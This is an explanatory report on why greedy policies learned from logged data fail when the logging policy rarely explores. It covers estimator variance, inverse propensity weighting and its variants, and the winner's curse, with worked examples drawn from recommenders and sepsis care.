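# Why greedy policies learned from logged data can fail when the logging policy rarely explores

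## What does it mean to learn a greedy policy from logged data?

Offline policy learning uses records of how a person or a system made a recurring decision in the past to work out how to make it in future. The records might be a streaming service's log of the items it recommended and whether users played them, or a hospital's charts of each patient's condition, treatment and outcome. From such records an analyst can estimate how well each action turns out in each situation. The simplest policy is then to always take the action with the highest estimate. This policy is greedy, meaning that it ignores how uncertain the estimates are. That does no harm on many logs, but it can do serious harm when nearly all the records are of one action, because a bad alternative with only a few records can look good by chance.

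### Decisions one at a time

The setting is easiest to define when each decision stands alone, a case called the contextual bandit. The decision maker observes a state s, which is everything they can take into account when choosing, and takes an action a from a list of possible ones. They then receive a reward r, a number that measures how well things went. The next state doesn't depend on what happened before. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) uses the example of a streaming platform's home page. The state is the user together with circumstances such as the time of day, the action is the item in the page's prominent slot, and the reward is 1 if the user streams the item and 0 otherwise. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) treats the contextual bandit as the one-step case of reinforcement learning,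 the study of how to learn decisions that maximize reward over time. Sequences of decisions, where each action shapes the states that follow, are covered later in this report.

A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and π(a|s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s. Write μ(s,a) for the true mean reward of action a in state s, which for 0-or-1 rewards is simply the chance of success. The value of a policy is the average reward it would earn in use:

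V(π) = Σₛ p(s) Σₐ π(a|s) μ(s,a)

Here p(s) is the fraction of the time that state s occurs. In each state, the best policy takes the action with the highest μ(s,a). We can't observe μ directly, so we learn from logged data.

The log is a list of records, each with a state, an action and a reward. The rule that chose the actions is the logging policy, π₀, which much of the literature calls the behavior policy. The probability π₀(a|s) that it takes action a in state s is that action's propensity. Engineers who built randomization into a recommender can look the propensities up, but if the actions were chosen by doctors on a ward, an analyst has to estimate them. Either way, each record shows only the reward of the action taken. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, treat this gap as the key difficulty in learning a policy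 from logged data. An analyst can check a prediction model against held-out records, but cannot directly check a policy that way, because the records lack the outcomes of the decisions it would have made differently.

Let n(s,a), the count, be the number of records with state s and action a. The natural estimate of an action's worth is its average logged reward:

μ̂(s,a) = (sum of the rewards in those records) / n(s,a)

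The greedy policy takes, in each state, the action with the largest estimated value μ̂(s,a). Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, call this action the "empirical best arm" and set the estimate to zero for an action with no records. When there are too many states for a table of averages, practitioners fit a predictive model to the log and choose the action with the highest prediction. A policy's suboptimality is the true value of the best policy minus the policy's own true value, so a high μ̂ does not reduce it.

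Even with unlimited data, averages like these are trustworthy only if nothing outside the recorded state influences both the action and the reward. A logging policy that chooses actions at random guarantees this, but medical records do not. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) point out in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* that sicker patients receive more aggressive treatment and also die more often, so an analyst who fails to adjust for severity may wrongly conclude that a helpful treatment increases deaths. This problem, called confounding, is separate from the failure of greedy policies on logs with little exploration, which arises even when the randomization is perfect.

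### Learning without trying things out

An online learner gathers its data by acting. Suppose an action with a true mean of 0.40 happens to succeed in 7 of its first 10 trials, giving it an estimate of 0.70, while a rival has a well-established estimate of 0.52. A greedy online learner switches to the overrated action and so collects more data on it. If the next 15 trials succeed at the true rate, they add 6 successes, and the estimate drops to 13/25 = 0.52, level with the rival's. The learner therefore loses its reason to prefer the worse action after trying it only 25 times.

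Offline, those 15 trials never happen. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines the setting as one where someone collects the dataset once, training does not change it, and the policy is used only after training is complete. The 0.70 therefore remains unchanged and determines the choice. Any correction will come from real users or patients after deployment, and only if someone is still measuring.

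Greedy online learning can also fail, but because of estimates that are too low. If a good action starts with a run of failures, it may look so poor that a greedy learner never tries it again, and so never gets the data to correct its estimate. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that greedy choice can accrue linear regret in the worst case, which means losing a fixed amount per decision forever, though it also reports that greedy choice often does well in practice. Acting on estimates therefore corrects the ones that are too high but may leave the ones that are too low. A fixed log corrects neither, and a greedy rule favors actions whose estimates are too high.

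People accept this handicap because the alternative is often worse. Levine and colleagues rule out treating patients with a partially trained policy. Jiang and Xie argue more broadly that when patients, users or students are part of the environment, accurate simulators are hard to build and an online learner's early experiments would fall on real people. Learning from a log of normal operations imposes no extra burden on anyone. But the log also fixes in advance the data available to the learner, so what it can learn depends on how the logging policy spread its choices across actions.

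### Three kinds of log

A well-mixed log has plenty of records of every action in every state that matters. The cleanest way to get one is to choose actions at random. *KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) lists a Yahoo news dataset with 45,811,883 records of 271 articles, all collected under a random policy. That averages about 169,000 records per article, before the records are divided by state.

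In a nearly deterministic log, the logging policy almost always took one action in a given state and took each other action with a small positive probability. If a state occurs 10,000 times and an action has a propensity of 0.001 in that state, the expected number of times the action was taken there is 10,000 × 0.001 = 10.

A log from a fully deterministic policy has no records of the alternatives. Large industrial systems often run this way because randomizing over a very large set of actions is inefficient and risky, according to *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's toy example, the logging policy always shows the same one of six possible rankings of three items, so the log has no data on the other five. Medical statisticians usually exclude such cases by assuming positivity, which requires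 that every patient in the study had some chance of each treatment. For example, *Trial emulation and survival analysis for disease incidence registers* (Olarte Parra, Waernbaum and colleagues, 2022) compares immediate kidney transplantation with starting on dialysis only among patients for whom both were possible in principle.

On a fully deterministic log, a greedy rule based on a table of averages keeps choosing the usual action if that action has ever earned a positive reward, unseen actions get an estimate of zero, and rewards are never negative. The rule cannot discover a better action, but noise about the alternatives cannot mislead it either, because the log has no data on them. A fitted model that extrapolates to unseen actions loses this protection. A nearly deterministic log is more of a problem because it has enough records of each alternative to produce an estimate, but too few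 to make that estimate reliable.

Douglas and colleagues describe families of logging policies with a single setting that runs from uniform randomization to always taking the action with the best current score, so the boundaries between types of logging policy are not sharp. Commercial pressure favors less randomization, because every random recommendation goes to a real user.

### Where nearly deterministic logs come from

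In industry, logging policies often explore rarely by design. An existing system makes the decisions, and engineers add a little randomness so that the data will be of some use later. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019) describes adding this kind of exploration to a deterministic policy of hand-written rules. The simplest method, ε-greedy, follows the existing policy except in a small share ε of cases, when it picks an action at random. With 20 actions and ε = 0.1, each action that the existing policy does not prefer has a propensity of about 0.005. The paper advises against this method, partly because it spends as many trials on hopeless actions as on plausible ones.

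The KuaiRand dataset shows the same practice at full scale on Kuaishou, a Chinese video app with more than 300 million daily users. For about two weeks in April and May 2022, each time the recommender produced a list of videos for one of the selected users, the system had a fixed probability of replacing one randomly chosen video with another drawn uniformly from a pool of 7,583. *When Category Means Move* (2026), an audit of the data, makes clear that the random videos appeared within ordinary recommendation lists and that no separate group of users saw only random videos.

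The published data hold 1,186,059 random insertions and 322,278,385 ordinary recommendations. The ratio of the two is not a propensity, because the ordinary records cover a longer period and Kuaishou does not disclose the insertion probability. Because the draw is uniform, the insertions give any one video at most a 1-in-7,583 chance, about 0.00013, of landing in a given slot. They average about 156 per video, spread across 27,285 users. If each user counts as a separate state, fewer than six in a thousand user-video pairs have a random record.

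In medicine, the imbalance arises without anyone designing it, because doctors share training and guidelines and tend to treat similar patients similarly. Gottesman and colleagues studied the records of 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis, in which an infection leads to organ dysfunction. Every four hours, there were 25 possible actions, each combining one of five levels of intravenous fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure). Most of the sickest patients had received aggressive treatment, and many of them had died anyway. There was almost no data on leaving such patients untreated. The learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for these patients, which made little clinical sense.

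This is a chain of decisions with possible confounding, so it cannot show how much of the error was noise. Jeter and colleagues (2019) suspected noise in a similar system, the AI Clinician, which is well known for recommending sepsis treatment. As *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) summarizes their critique, the common treatments for severely ill patients have consistently low rewards in the records, while rarer ones may have high but noisy estimates. The system's developers, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that they had restricted it to actions that clinicians took relatively often. In 513 of its 750 patient states, more than 5% of the recorded decisions matched the recommended action. In the other 237, 5% or less did. Whether this is a problem depends on how many records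 each state has, because 5% of 10,000 records is 500, which is enough for many purposes, while 5% of 200 is 10.

### A small log to work with

Real logs often have several problems at once, so it helps to consider an artificial log with only one. It has one state and 10,000 records, each with a reward of 0 or 1. The logging policy chose randomly among eleven actions, with fixed propensities and no confounding. The usual action has a propensity of 0.99, and the other ten have propensities of 0.001 each. We would expect about 10 records for each of those ten actions, and we assume exactly 10 to simplify the arithmetic.

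| | Propensity | Count | True mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual action | 0.99 | 9,900 | 0.52 |
| Each of the ten alternatives | 0.001 | 10 | 0.40 |

The usual action is truly the best one, as it might be in a system that people have tuned for years. Always taking it is the best policy, with a value of 0.52. The logging policy, which takes another action 1% of the time, has a value of 0.99 × 0.52 + 0.01 × 0.40 = 0.5188. Its suboptimality is 0.0012, or 12 lost successes per 10,000 decisions, so continuing to use it would be nearly optimal. A policy that always takes one of the alternatives has a suboptimality of 0.12, or 1,200 lost successes per 10,000 decisions.

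The analyst doesn't know the true mean of any action and has only eleven averages, one over 9,900 records and ten over 10 records each. The greedy rule picks the action with the largest average.

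## Why are estimates so noisy for actions the log rarely took?

How far an average tends to stray from the truth depends on how many records went into it. Suppose the rewards for action a in state s vary independently around their true mean with variance σ²(s,a). The sum of n(s,a) such rewards has variance n(s,a) × σ²(s,a). Dividing the sum by n(s,a) to get the average divides the variance by n(s,a)², which leaves

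Var[μ̂(s,a)] = σ²(s,a) / n(s,a)

The square root of this variance is the standard error, roughly the typical gap between the estimate and the true mean. In a log of N records, state s occurs about N p(s) times, and the logging policy takes action a in a fraction π₀(a|s) of those cases. Putting in the expected count gives

Var[μ̂(s,a)] ≈ σ²(s,a) / (N p(s) π₀(a|s))

So if the propensity falls by a factor of 100, the standard error rises by a factor of 10.

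For 0-or-1 rewards, σ² equals μ(1 − μ). In the running example, that is 0.52 × 0.48 = 0.2496 for the usual action and 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24 for an alternative, so single rewards are about equally variable. But the log contains 9,900 rewards for the usual action and only 10 for each alternative, so the standard errors are √(0.2496/9,900) ≈ 0.005 and √(0.24/10) ≈ 0.155. The usual action's estimate will almost certainly fall between 0.50 and 0.54, while an alternative's could easily be 0.2 or 0.6.

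If the count varies from log to log around its expected value of 10, the alternative's standard error rises slightly, to about 0.165, because logs with 5 or 6 records add more error than logs with 14 or 15 remove. Extra records of the usual action don't make the estimates for the alternatives more precise. To estimate one alternative as precisely as the usual action, an analyst would need about 9,500 records of it, which would require a log of about 9.5 million records at a propensity of 0.001.

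### Dividing by the propensity

When there are too many states for a table of averages, analysts often estimate the value of a whole policy directly, by inverse propensity weighting (IPW), also known as inverse propensity scoring or importance sampling:

V̂(π) = (1/N) Σᵢ [π(aᵢ|sᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ|sᵢ)] rᵢ

The ratio in brackets is the record's weight. For a policy that always takes one action, the weight is 1/π₀ on records of that action and 0 on all others. An action with a propensity of 0.001 turns up about once in 1,000 decisions, so counting each of its rewards 1,000 times makes up for its rarity on average. IPW is therefore unbiased, meaning its estimates average to the true value over many possible logs. This holds only if the propensities are correct and the logging policy had some chance of taking every action the new policy might take (the support condition).

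The variance is easy to derive with one state. Write p for the propensity of the action in question. Each record contributes r/p with probability p and otherwise contributes 0. The mean contribution is μ. The mean of its square is p × (σ² + μ²)/p², or (σ² + μ²)/p, because the mean of r² is σ² + μ². Subtracting μ² and averaging over N records gives

Var[V̂] = (1/N) [σ²/p + μ²(1 − p)/p]

*On Minimax Optimal Offline Policy Evaluation* (Li, Munos and Szepesvári, 2014) proves the general version of this formula. The term σ²/p comes from noise in the rewards and matches the variance of the sample mean. The term μ²(1 − p)/p comes from chance variation in how often the log contains the action, and it would remain even if the action always earned the same reward. Both grow as one over the propensity. For an alternative in the example, dividing the two terms by N gives 0.024 and 0.016, so the standard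 error is √0.040 ≈ 0.20.

Each rewarded record adds 1/(10,000 × 0.001) = 0.1 to this estimate. IPW in effect divides the alternative's total reward by its expected count, 10, whatever its actual count. If the logging policy took the alternative 15 times, with 6 successes, the sample mean would be 6/15 = 0.40 but the IPW estimate would be 6/10 = 0.60. As Li and colleagues point out, the sample mean is a form of IPW that replaces the true propensity with the alternative's observed frequency, here 15/10,000. Even an analyst who knows the exact propensity can get a better estimate by using the observed frequency instead.

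The sample mean is not always more accurate than IPW. Nedelec, Le Roux and Perchet (2017), in *A comparative study of counterfactual estimators*, simulated 20 actions and varied how much of the error came from reward noise. The sample mean had the smallest error when rewards were nearly deterministic, and IPW beat it when reward noise dominated. With an expected count of 10 and 0-or-1 rewards, IPW has the smaller error when the success rate is below about 0.115, so it can be the better choice for rare events such as ad clicks. *Minimax Off-Policy Evaluation for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) shows that, with known propensities, an estimator that switches between the two methods attains the best possible worst-case error rate at every sample size.

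Estimates get even noisier when the propensity varies across the log. Suppose an alternative had a propensity of 0.0019 in the first half of the log and 0.0001 in the second, because the system explored less. The expected count is still 10, but one success in the second half now adds 1.0 to the estimate, and the standard error rises from 0.20 to 0.46. *Policy learning "without" overlap* (Jin, Ren and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a common problem with logs from adaptive algorithms, which try apparently poor actions less and less. Nedelec and colleagues prove that if the propensities were fixed in advance, dividing by their average over the whole log never increases the variance. Here it brings the standard error back to 0.20. Estimates can also be unstable when the analyst has to estimate the propensities. In experiments with three and five logging policies, *Variational Approach to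 Optimal IPS Estimator for Multi-logger Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) traces this instability to estimated propensities that were noisy or close to zero.

Logging actions uniformly would reduce this noise. If the logging policy had chosen uniformly among the eleven actions, each would have about 909 records, and its sample mean would have a standard error of about 0.016. Douglas and colleagues prove that uniform logging minimizes the worst-case error of IPW when the designer knows nothing about the rewards or the policy to be evaluated, but they note that it stops being optimal once the designer has some information about the rewards.

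Once the log is fixed, a better estimator can reduce the error only to a certain point. Li and colleagues show that if an analyst knows only bounds on the means and variances of the rewards, no estimator can guarantee a mean squared error below a quarter of σ²/(Np). For large logs, this limit approaches σ²/(Np). An analyst can get below it only with a further assumption, such as that similar actions earn similar rewards.

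### What lower variance costs

Doubly robust estimation combines IPW with a model that predicts rewards. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, start from the model's prediction and use the logged rewards to correct it:

V̂(π) = (1/N) Σᵢ [r̂(sᵢ,π) + (π(aᵢ|sᵢ)/π₀(aᵢ|sᵢ)) (rᵢ − r̂(sᵢ,aᵢ))]

Here r̂(s,a) is the predicted reward and r̂(s,π) is its average over the actions the new policy would take. Because the weights now multiply only the model's errors, the variance in the one-state case becomes (1/N)[σ²/p + Δ²(1 − p)/p], where Δ is the predicted mean minus the true mean. If the model predicts 0.50 for an alternative whose true mean is 0.40, the standard error falls from 0.200 to 0.158. A perfect model would lower it only to 0.155, because σ²/p does not depend on the model.

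With correct propensities, the doubly robust estimate is unbiased however poor the model is. If the propensities are wrong, its bias is (1 − ρ)Δ, where ρ is the true propensity divided by the one the analyst used. If the analyst used 0.002 instead of 0.001, the doubly robust estimate would average 0.45, while plain IPW would average 0.20. These formulas assume the model was fixed before the analyst looked at the log. If it were fitted to the same ten records, their noise would also affect its predictions.

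Dudík and colleagues tested doubly robust estimation on nine classification datasets, revealing the outcome of only one randomly chosen label in each record. It had lower error than IPW and led to better policies. But the logging was uniform over at most 26 labels, so no propensity was below about 0.038, and the experiment provides little evidence about how the method performs at a propensity of 0.001.

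Weight clipping limits how much any one record can affect the estimate. *Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces* (Aouali and Sakhi, 2026) analyzes a version that replaces the propensity in the denominator with max(π₀, τ) for some threshold τ. With τ = 0.01, an alternative's weight drops from 1,000 to 100 and its standard error from 0.20 to 0.02, but its average estimate also drops, from 0.40 to 0.04. This bias is always downward when rewards are never negative, and *Double Clipping* (2023) proposes a second clipping step to offset it.

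This protects against overrating rare actions by lowering the estimates for all of them, including good ones. If one of the alternatives truly succeeded 90% of the time, its clipped estimate would average 0.09, and a learner would stay with the usual action at 0.52 no matter how much data it had. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) shows that the true value exceeds the average clipped estimate by at most the maximum reward times one minus the average clipped weight. In the example the average clipped weight is 0.1, so we learn only that the alternative's value lies between 0.04 and 0.94.

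The best threshold here is milder, at 0.00125. It gives a root mean squared error (a measure that combines bias and standard error) of 0.18, compared with 0.20 without clipping. Finding that threshold exactly requires the true mean, which is what the analyst is trying to estimate. *Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization* (2026) instead chooses the threshold that minimizes an error estimate computed from the log.

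Analysts can also clip the weights inside a doubly robust estimator. *Doubly robust off-policy evaluation with shrinkage* (2019) explains that the strictest clipping leaves only the reward model, and relaxing it restores the full doubly robust estimator. Clipping therefore pulls the estimates of rare actions toward the model's predictions, which may be too high or too low.

Self-normalization divides the weighted sum of rewards by the sum of the weights instead of by N. For a policy that always takes one action in the one-state example, the weights cancel and the result is the sample mean of that action's logged rewards. With many states, self-normalization still corrects for an overall excess or shortage of matching records, but not for an excess or shortage within individual states. It also introduces a bias that shrinks as the log grows, as *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation*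 (2026) notes. In the extreme case of a log with one record, any positive weight cancels and the estimate is the logged reward, whatever policy is being evaluated.

Self-normalization also helps with what Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, call propensity overfitting. Suppose every action always earns a reward of 1. An action with an expected count of 10 that appears 15 times gets an IPW estimate of 1.5, so a learner favors it only because it appeared more often than expected. The self-normalized estimate is 1. Adding a constant to every reward shifts the self-normalized estimate by exactly that constant, which is one reason *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) prefers it to clipping.

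The table compares the methods for one alternative over many logs of 10,000 records each. The alternative's true mean is 0.40, the model predicts 0.50, and the methods that use clipping have a threshold of 0.01.

| Estimator | Average estimate | Standard error | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPW | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Sample mean or self-normalized IPW | 0.40 | 0.165 | 0.165 |
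| Doubly robust | 0.40 | 0.158 | 0.158 |
| Clipped IPW | 0.04 | 0.020 | 0.361 |
| Clipped doubly robust | 0.49 | 0.016 | 0.091 |

Clipped doubly robust estimation performs best only because the model is off by just 0.10. If the model had predicted 0.90, the average estimate would be 0.85, and the small standard error would make that estimate look trustworthy. None of the three unclipped methods gets the standard error much below 0.155, which is large enough that a rule that picks the highest of eleven estimates can pick the wrong action.

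### When the count is zero

With one state and N = 10,000 records, the chance that an action with propensity p = 0.001 never appears is (1 − p)^N, or about 0.00005. In a state that occurs only 1,000 times, that chance is about 0.37, so on average three to four of the ten alternatives would have no records there, and their estimates would depend entirely on the estimation method.

For an action with no records, most implementations of the sample mean default to zero, as Nedelec and colleagues report. IPW also gives zero, because no record contributes to the sum. Whether zero is a cautious guess depends on how the analyst coded the rewards. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, zero is the worst possible mean. If success counts as 0 and failure as −1, the usual action in the example has a mean of −0.48, each alternative has −0.60, and an action with no records gets 0, the best possible score.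 A greedy rule would then choose the action with no records, even though only the reward coding has changed.

Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, show that unlimited data does not help if the propensity is zero. In their example, rewards lie between −1 and 0, a good policy is worth −0.1 and a bad one −0.7. The bad policy gives 60% of its probability to actions the logging policy never took. If those actions always earn −1, IPW leaves out a contribution of −0.6 and estimates the bad policy at −0.1, the same as the good one. They also found this effect in image classification experiments, where IPW learned much worse policies after they shifted rewards from the range 0 to 1 down to −1 to 0.

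Self-normalization implies a different value for actions the log never took. Take a policy that chooses the usual action 10% of the time and a never-logged action 90% of the time. IPW would estimate the policy's value at about 0.052, as if the new action always failed. The self-normalized estimate would be about 0.52, as if the new action were exactly as good as the usual one. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) warns that a learner can exploit this by moving probability away from the data, which shrinks the sum of weights in the denominator and raises the estimate.

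A reward model, alone or inside a doubly robust estimator, estimates rewards for actions with little or no data by extrapolating from other actions and states. Doubly robust estimation was among the best methods in experiments by Sachdeva and colleagues, but its performance fell substantially when they gave its reward model fewer input features. Allowing only actions with support did poorly, perhaps because it ruled out the best ones. Sachdeva and colleagues recommend instead limiting how much probability a policy can put on unsupported actions. An analyst can estimate that probability as one minus the policy's average IPW weight.

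These problems come from missing information, unlike the noise in an average over ten records. More records of the usual action fix neither the missing information nor the noise. A longer log from the same policy reduces the noise if the policy's propensity for the rare action is positive, but if the propensity is zero, no amount of data from that policy helps.

As the propensity p falls to zero, the error in the IPW estimate changes from variance to bias. At p = 0.00001, a log of 10,000 records has about a 90% chance of containing no record of the action, in which case IPW gives 0. A single success would give an estimate of 1/(10,000 × 0.00001) = 10, for a reward that can't exceed 1. These overestimates are just frequent enough to bring the average across logs to the true value of 0.40, so IPW is still unbiased, but its standard error is about 2. As p shrinks further, the standard error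 grows without limit. At p = 0, which is the propensity of any action a deterministic logging policy never takes, the support condition fails. The estimate is then 0 in every log, so it has no variance but a bias of −0.40.

### Evaluating rankings from a deterministic log

Some systems can only produce deterministic logs. In real-time auctions for online advertising space, the highest bidder always wins, and *Breaking Determinism* (2025) reports that business or performance constraints often rule out randomizing the result.

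For ranked lists, Tanaka and colleagues propose using the randomness of users' clicks instead. In their toy example of one fixed ranking of three items, a new policy spreads its choices over several rankings. The paper counts how many weights are undefined because the logging policy gives them a propensity of zero:

| What the weight compares | Undefined weights |
|---|---|
| Whole rankings | 5 of 6 |
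| The top one, two or three items, in order | 12 of 15 |
| One item in one position | 6 of 9 |

(The paper's text gives 3 of 15 for the middle row, but its table shows 3 defined and 12 undefined.) The new policy uses the logged ranking only 10% of the time, so IPW on whole rankings leaves out the reward from the other 90%.

The proposed estimator, click-based inverse propensity score, weights each item by its click probability under the new policy divided by its click probability under the logging policy. In the toy example, users click the third item with probability 0.2 under the logging policy and would click it with probability 0.48 under the new one, so each reward that follows a click on it, such as a purchase, counts 2.4 times. The logging policy does not need to vary its ranking, because users sometimes click items lower down.

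The method is unbiased under two conditions. Any item that users might click under the new policy must also have some chance of a click under the logging policy. And once a user has clicked an item, the expected reward must not depend on the rest of the ranking. The analyst also needs the click probabilities, including those for rankings that a given kind of user never saw in the log. In the experiments, a neural network trained on the log estimated these probabilities. The method therefore still has to extrapolate clicks, though not the final reward.

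In simulations with a fully deterministic logging policy, the click-based estimator had much lower error than the older ones. Its error rose only slightly when the rest of the ranking did affect rewards after a click. A separate test used each estimator to choose between the logging policy and a new policy that was truly better. The older estimators led to the wrong choice in all 100 trials because they left out most of the new policy's reward.

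These simulations used six items and rankings of length six, so every user saw every item. A harder test used viewing data from KuaiRec, another dataset from the Kuaishou video app, with simulated clicks. It had ten items but only six places in each ranking, so four items had no chance of a click from any given user. The click-based estimator was noticeably biased in this test, though its error was still lower than that of the older methods. An item that never appears in the list, or an advertisement that never wins its auction, also has a click probability of zero, so the analyst must again rely on a default or a model.

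## How does choosing the highest estimate turn noise into a bad choice?

Each of the eleven averages in the running example is unbiased, but the highest one tends to overestimate its action's value, because an action often ranks first through good luck. If some estimates are much noisier than others, the greedy rule also tends to choose the wrong action.

### Why the highest estimate is too high

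Take k options with true values μ₁, …, μₖ and unbiased estimates μ̂₁, …, μ̂ₖ, and let b be the option that is truly best. In any log, the highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate for b, since b is one of the candidates. Averaging over many logs gives

E[maxᵢ μ̂ᵢ] ≥ E[μ̂_b] = μ_b = maxᵢ μᵢ

The highest estimate is, on average, at least as high as the true value of the best option, b. It is strictly higher on average if another option sometimes gets a higher estimate than b. Since the chosen option can't be truly better than b, the highest estimate overstates the chosen option's value by at least as much as it overstates b's. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof along these lines. The proof requires the estimates to be unbiased, but not independent, normally distributed or equally noisy.

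The effect grows with the number of options. If the options are equally good and their estimates are independent and normal with the same standard error, the highest estimate is too high by an average of 0.56 standard errors with two options, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten. The ten alternatives in the running example each have a true mean of 0.40 and a standard error of 0.155, so the highest estimate should average about 0.40 + 1.54 × 0.155 ≈ 0.64. An exact calculation with binomial probabilities also gives 0.64.

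The highest estimate overstates the value less when the estimates share errors. Suppose two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the higher one usually overstates the value. If the two errors always go the same way, the higher estimate is too high only half the time and has no bias. Business decisions can involve shared errors, such as when every plan for developing an oil field relies on the same estimate of how much oil is there. A table of averages from a log lacks this protection because the averages for different actions come from different records.

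### From oil leases to learned policies

Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, described the effect in 1971 while trying to explain why oil companies had earned poor returns on leases in the Gulf of Mexico. Thaler (1988) credits them with the first discussion of the winner's curse. In his version of their argument, the drilling rights are worth the same to every company, and each company's experts make an unbiased estimate of that value. The company with the highest estimate tends to bid the most, so the winner is often the company that overestimated the most. A company's estimates can be right on average across all the tracts it bids on and still be too high for the tracts it wins. *On Competitive Bidding* develops a mathematical model that supports this hypothesis and extends it to more general conditions.

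The same thing happens without an auction when one decision maker compares several estimates. Harrison and March (1984) used the term postdecision surprise for the difference between how a decision turns out and what the decision maker expected. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that this surprise is negative on average for someone who always picks the highest estimate, and called the effect the optimizer's curse.

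Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, apply the winner's curse to policies learned from data. Even if a model is accurate overall, choosing the policy with the highest predicted value tends to select one whose value the model overestimates. They argue that the problem is much worse for modern policies that use detailed information about each individual, because many more errors can inflate a policy's predicted value.

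### What the greedy rule does in the running example

Because the usual action's estimate will almost certainly fall between 0.50 and 0.54, an alternative beats it with 6 or more successes in 10 trials, and loses to it with 5 or fewer. For an action with a true success rate of 0.40, the probability of 6 or more successes is

P(6 or more) = Σₖ₌₆¹⁰ C(10,k) × 0.4ᵏ × 0.6¹⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.166

The probability that none of the ten alternatives has an estimate high enough to be chosen is (1 − 0.166)¹⁰ ≈ 0.16. The greedy rule therefore picks an alternative with probability about 0.84. Each such mistake lowers the expected reward by 0.12, so the expected suboptimality is 0.84 × 0.12 ≈ 0.10.

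That is about 1,000 lost successes per 10,000 decisions, compared with 12 under the logging policy. Replacing the logging policy with the greedy policy therefore makes the average loss more than 80 times larger, even though the log comes from a perfectly randomized system and every estimate is unbiased.

The analyst, meanwhile, expects an improvement:

| Best record among the ten alternatives | Probability | Expected change from always taking the usual action | Actual change |
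|---|---|---|---|
| 5 successes or fewer | 0.16 | none | none |
| 6 successes | 0.41 | +0.08 | −0.12 |
| 7 successes | 0.31 | +0.18 | −0.12 |
| 8 successes or more | 0.12 | +0.28 or more | −0.12 |

When an alternative wins, its estimated success rate is at least 0.6 and averages 0.67. Its true rate is still 0.40, so the higher the estimate, the larger the error.

Much of the greedy rule's error comes from the number of alternatives. It would choose wrongly 17% of the time with only one alternative and 97% of the time with twenty, even though each estimate would be no noisier. With one alternative, its average loss would be 0.02.

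Having many states doesn't help either. Suppose a system has 1,000 equally common states, each with its own log like this one. If the analyst evaluates a policy fixed in advance, overestimates in some states tend to cancel underestimates in others. The greedy policy favors overestimates in every state, so these errors don't cancel. It would choose an alternative in about 838 of the 1,000 states, and its overall loss would almost certainly be close to 0.10.

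### An overstated value and a wrong choice

The winner's curse can make the decision maker expect too much from the chosen option, and it can accompany the choice of an option that is not the best. The overestimate can occur even when the choice is not a bad one. If three options are equally good, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 standard errors on average, but the decision maker loses nothing by choosing any of them.

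The table below shows how the two harms change as the options move apart, using three options with true values −Δ, 0 and Δ and estimates with a standard error of 1. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives new figures for this case because the original simulation had an error. At Δ = 1, for example, the average overstatement is 0.54, rather than the 0.22 first reported. The original figures match the average gap between the highest estimate and the true value of the best option, so subtracting them from the corrected figures gives the average suboptimality, shown in the last column.

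| Δ | Average overstatement | Probability of choosing the best option | Average suboptimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| 1.2 | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 0.92 | 0.16 |

The overstatement falls steadily as the options become easier to tell apart. The suboptimality first rises and then falls, because choosing the wrong option makes little difference when the options are nearly equal and is rare when they are far apart.

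Jin and colleagues connect the two harms with a formula. Let π* be the best policy and π̂ the greedy policy, and let V̂ be the estimated value of a policy. Then

V(π*) − V(π̂) = [V(π*) − V̂(π*)] + [V̂(π*) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)]

The estimates on the right cancel, so the equation always holds. The first bracket is how far the best policy's estimate from the log falls below its true value. The second is the best policy's estimate minus the greedy policy's, which is never positive because the greedy policy has the highest estimate. The third is how far the greedy policy's estimate exceeds its true value, which is the overstatement from the winner's curse.

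The table below shows this calculation for the running example, first for a single log in which the usual action scores exactly 0.52 and the best alternative scores 0.70, and then averaged over many logs.

| Part of the suboptimality | Single log | Average over many logs |
|---|---|---|
| Underestimate of the best policy | 0 | 0 |
| Difference between the two estimates | −0.18 | −0.12 |
| Overestimate of the greedy policy | +0.30 | +0.22 |
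| Total suboptimality | 0.12 | 0.10 |

With unbiased estimates, the first part averages to zero because the best policy is the same in every log. The second part can only reduce the total. The average suboptimality therefore can't exceed the average of the remaining part, the overestimate of the greedy policy's value. Jin and colleagues consider this part the hardest to control, since a policy may be the greedy choice because its estimate has a large error.

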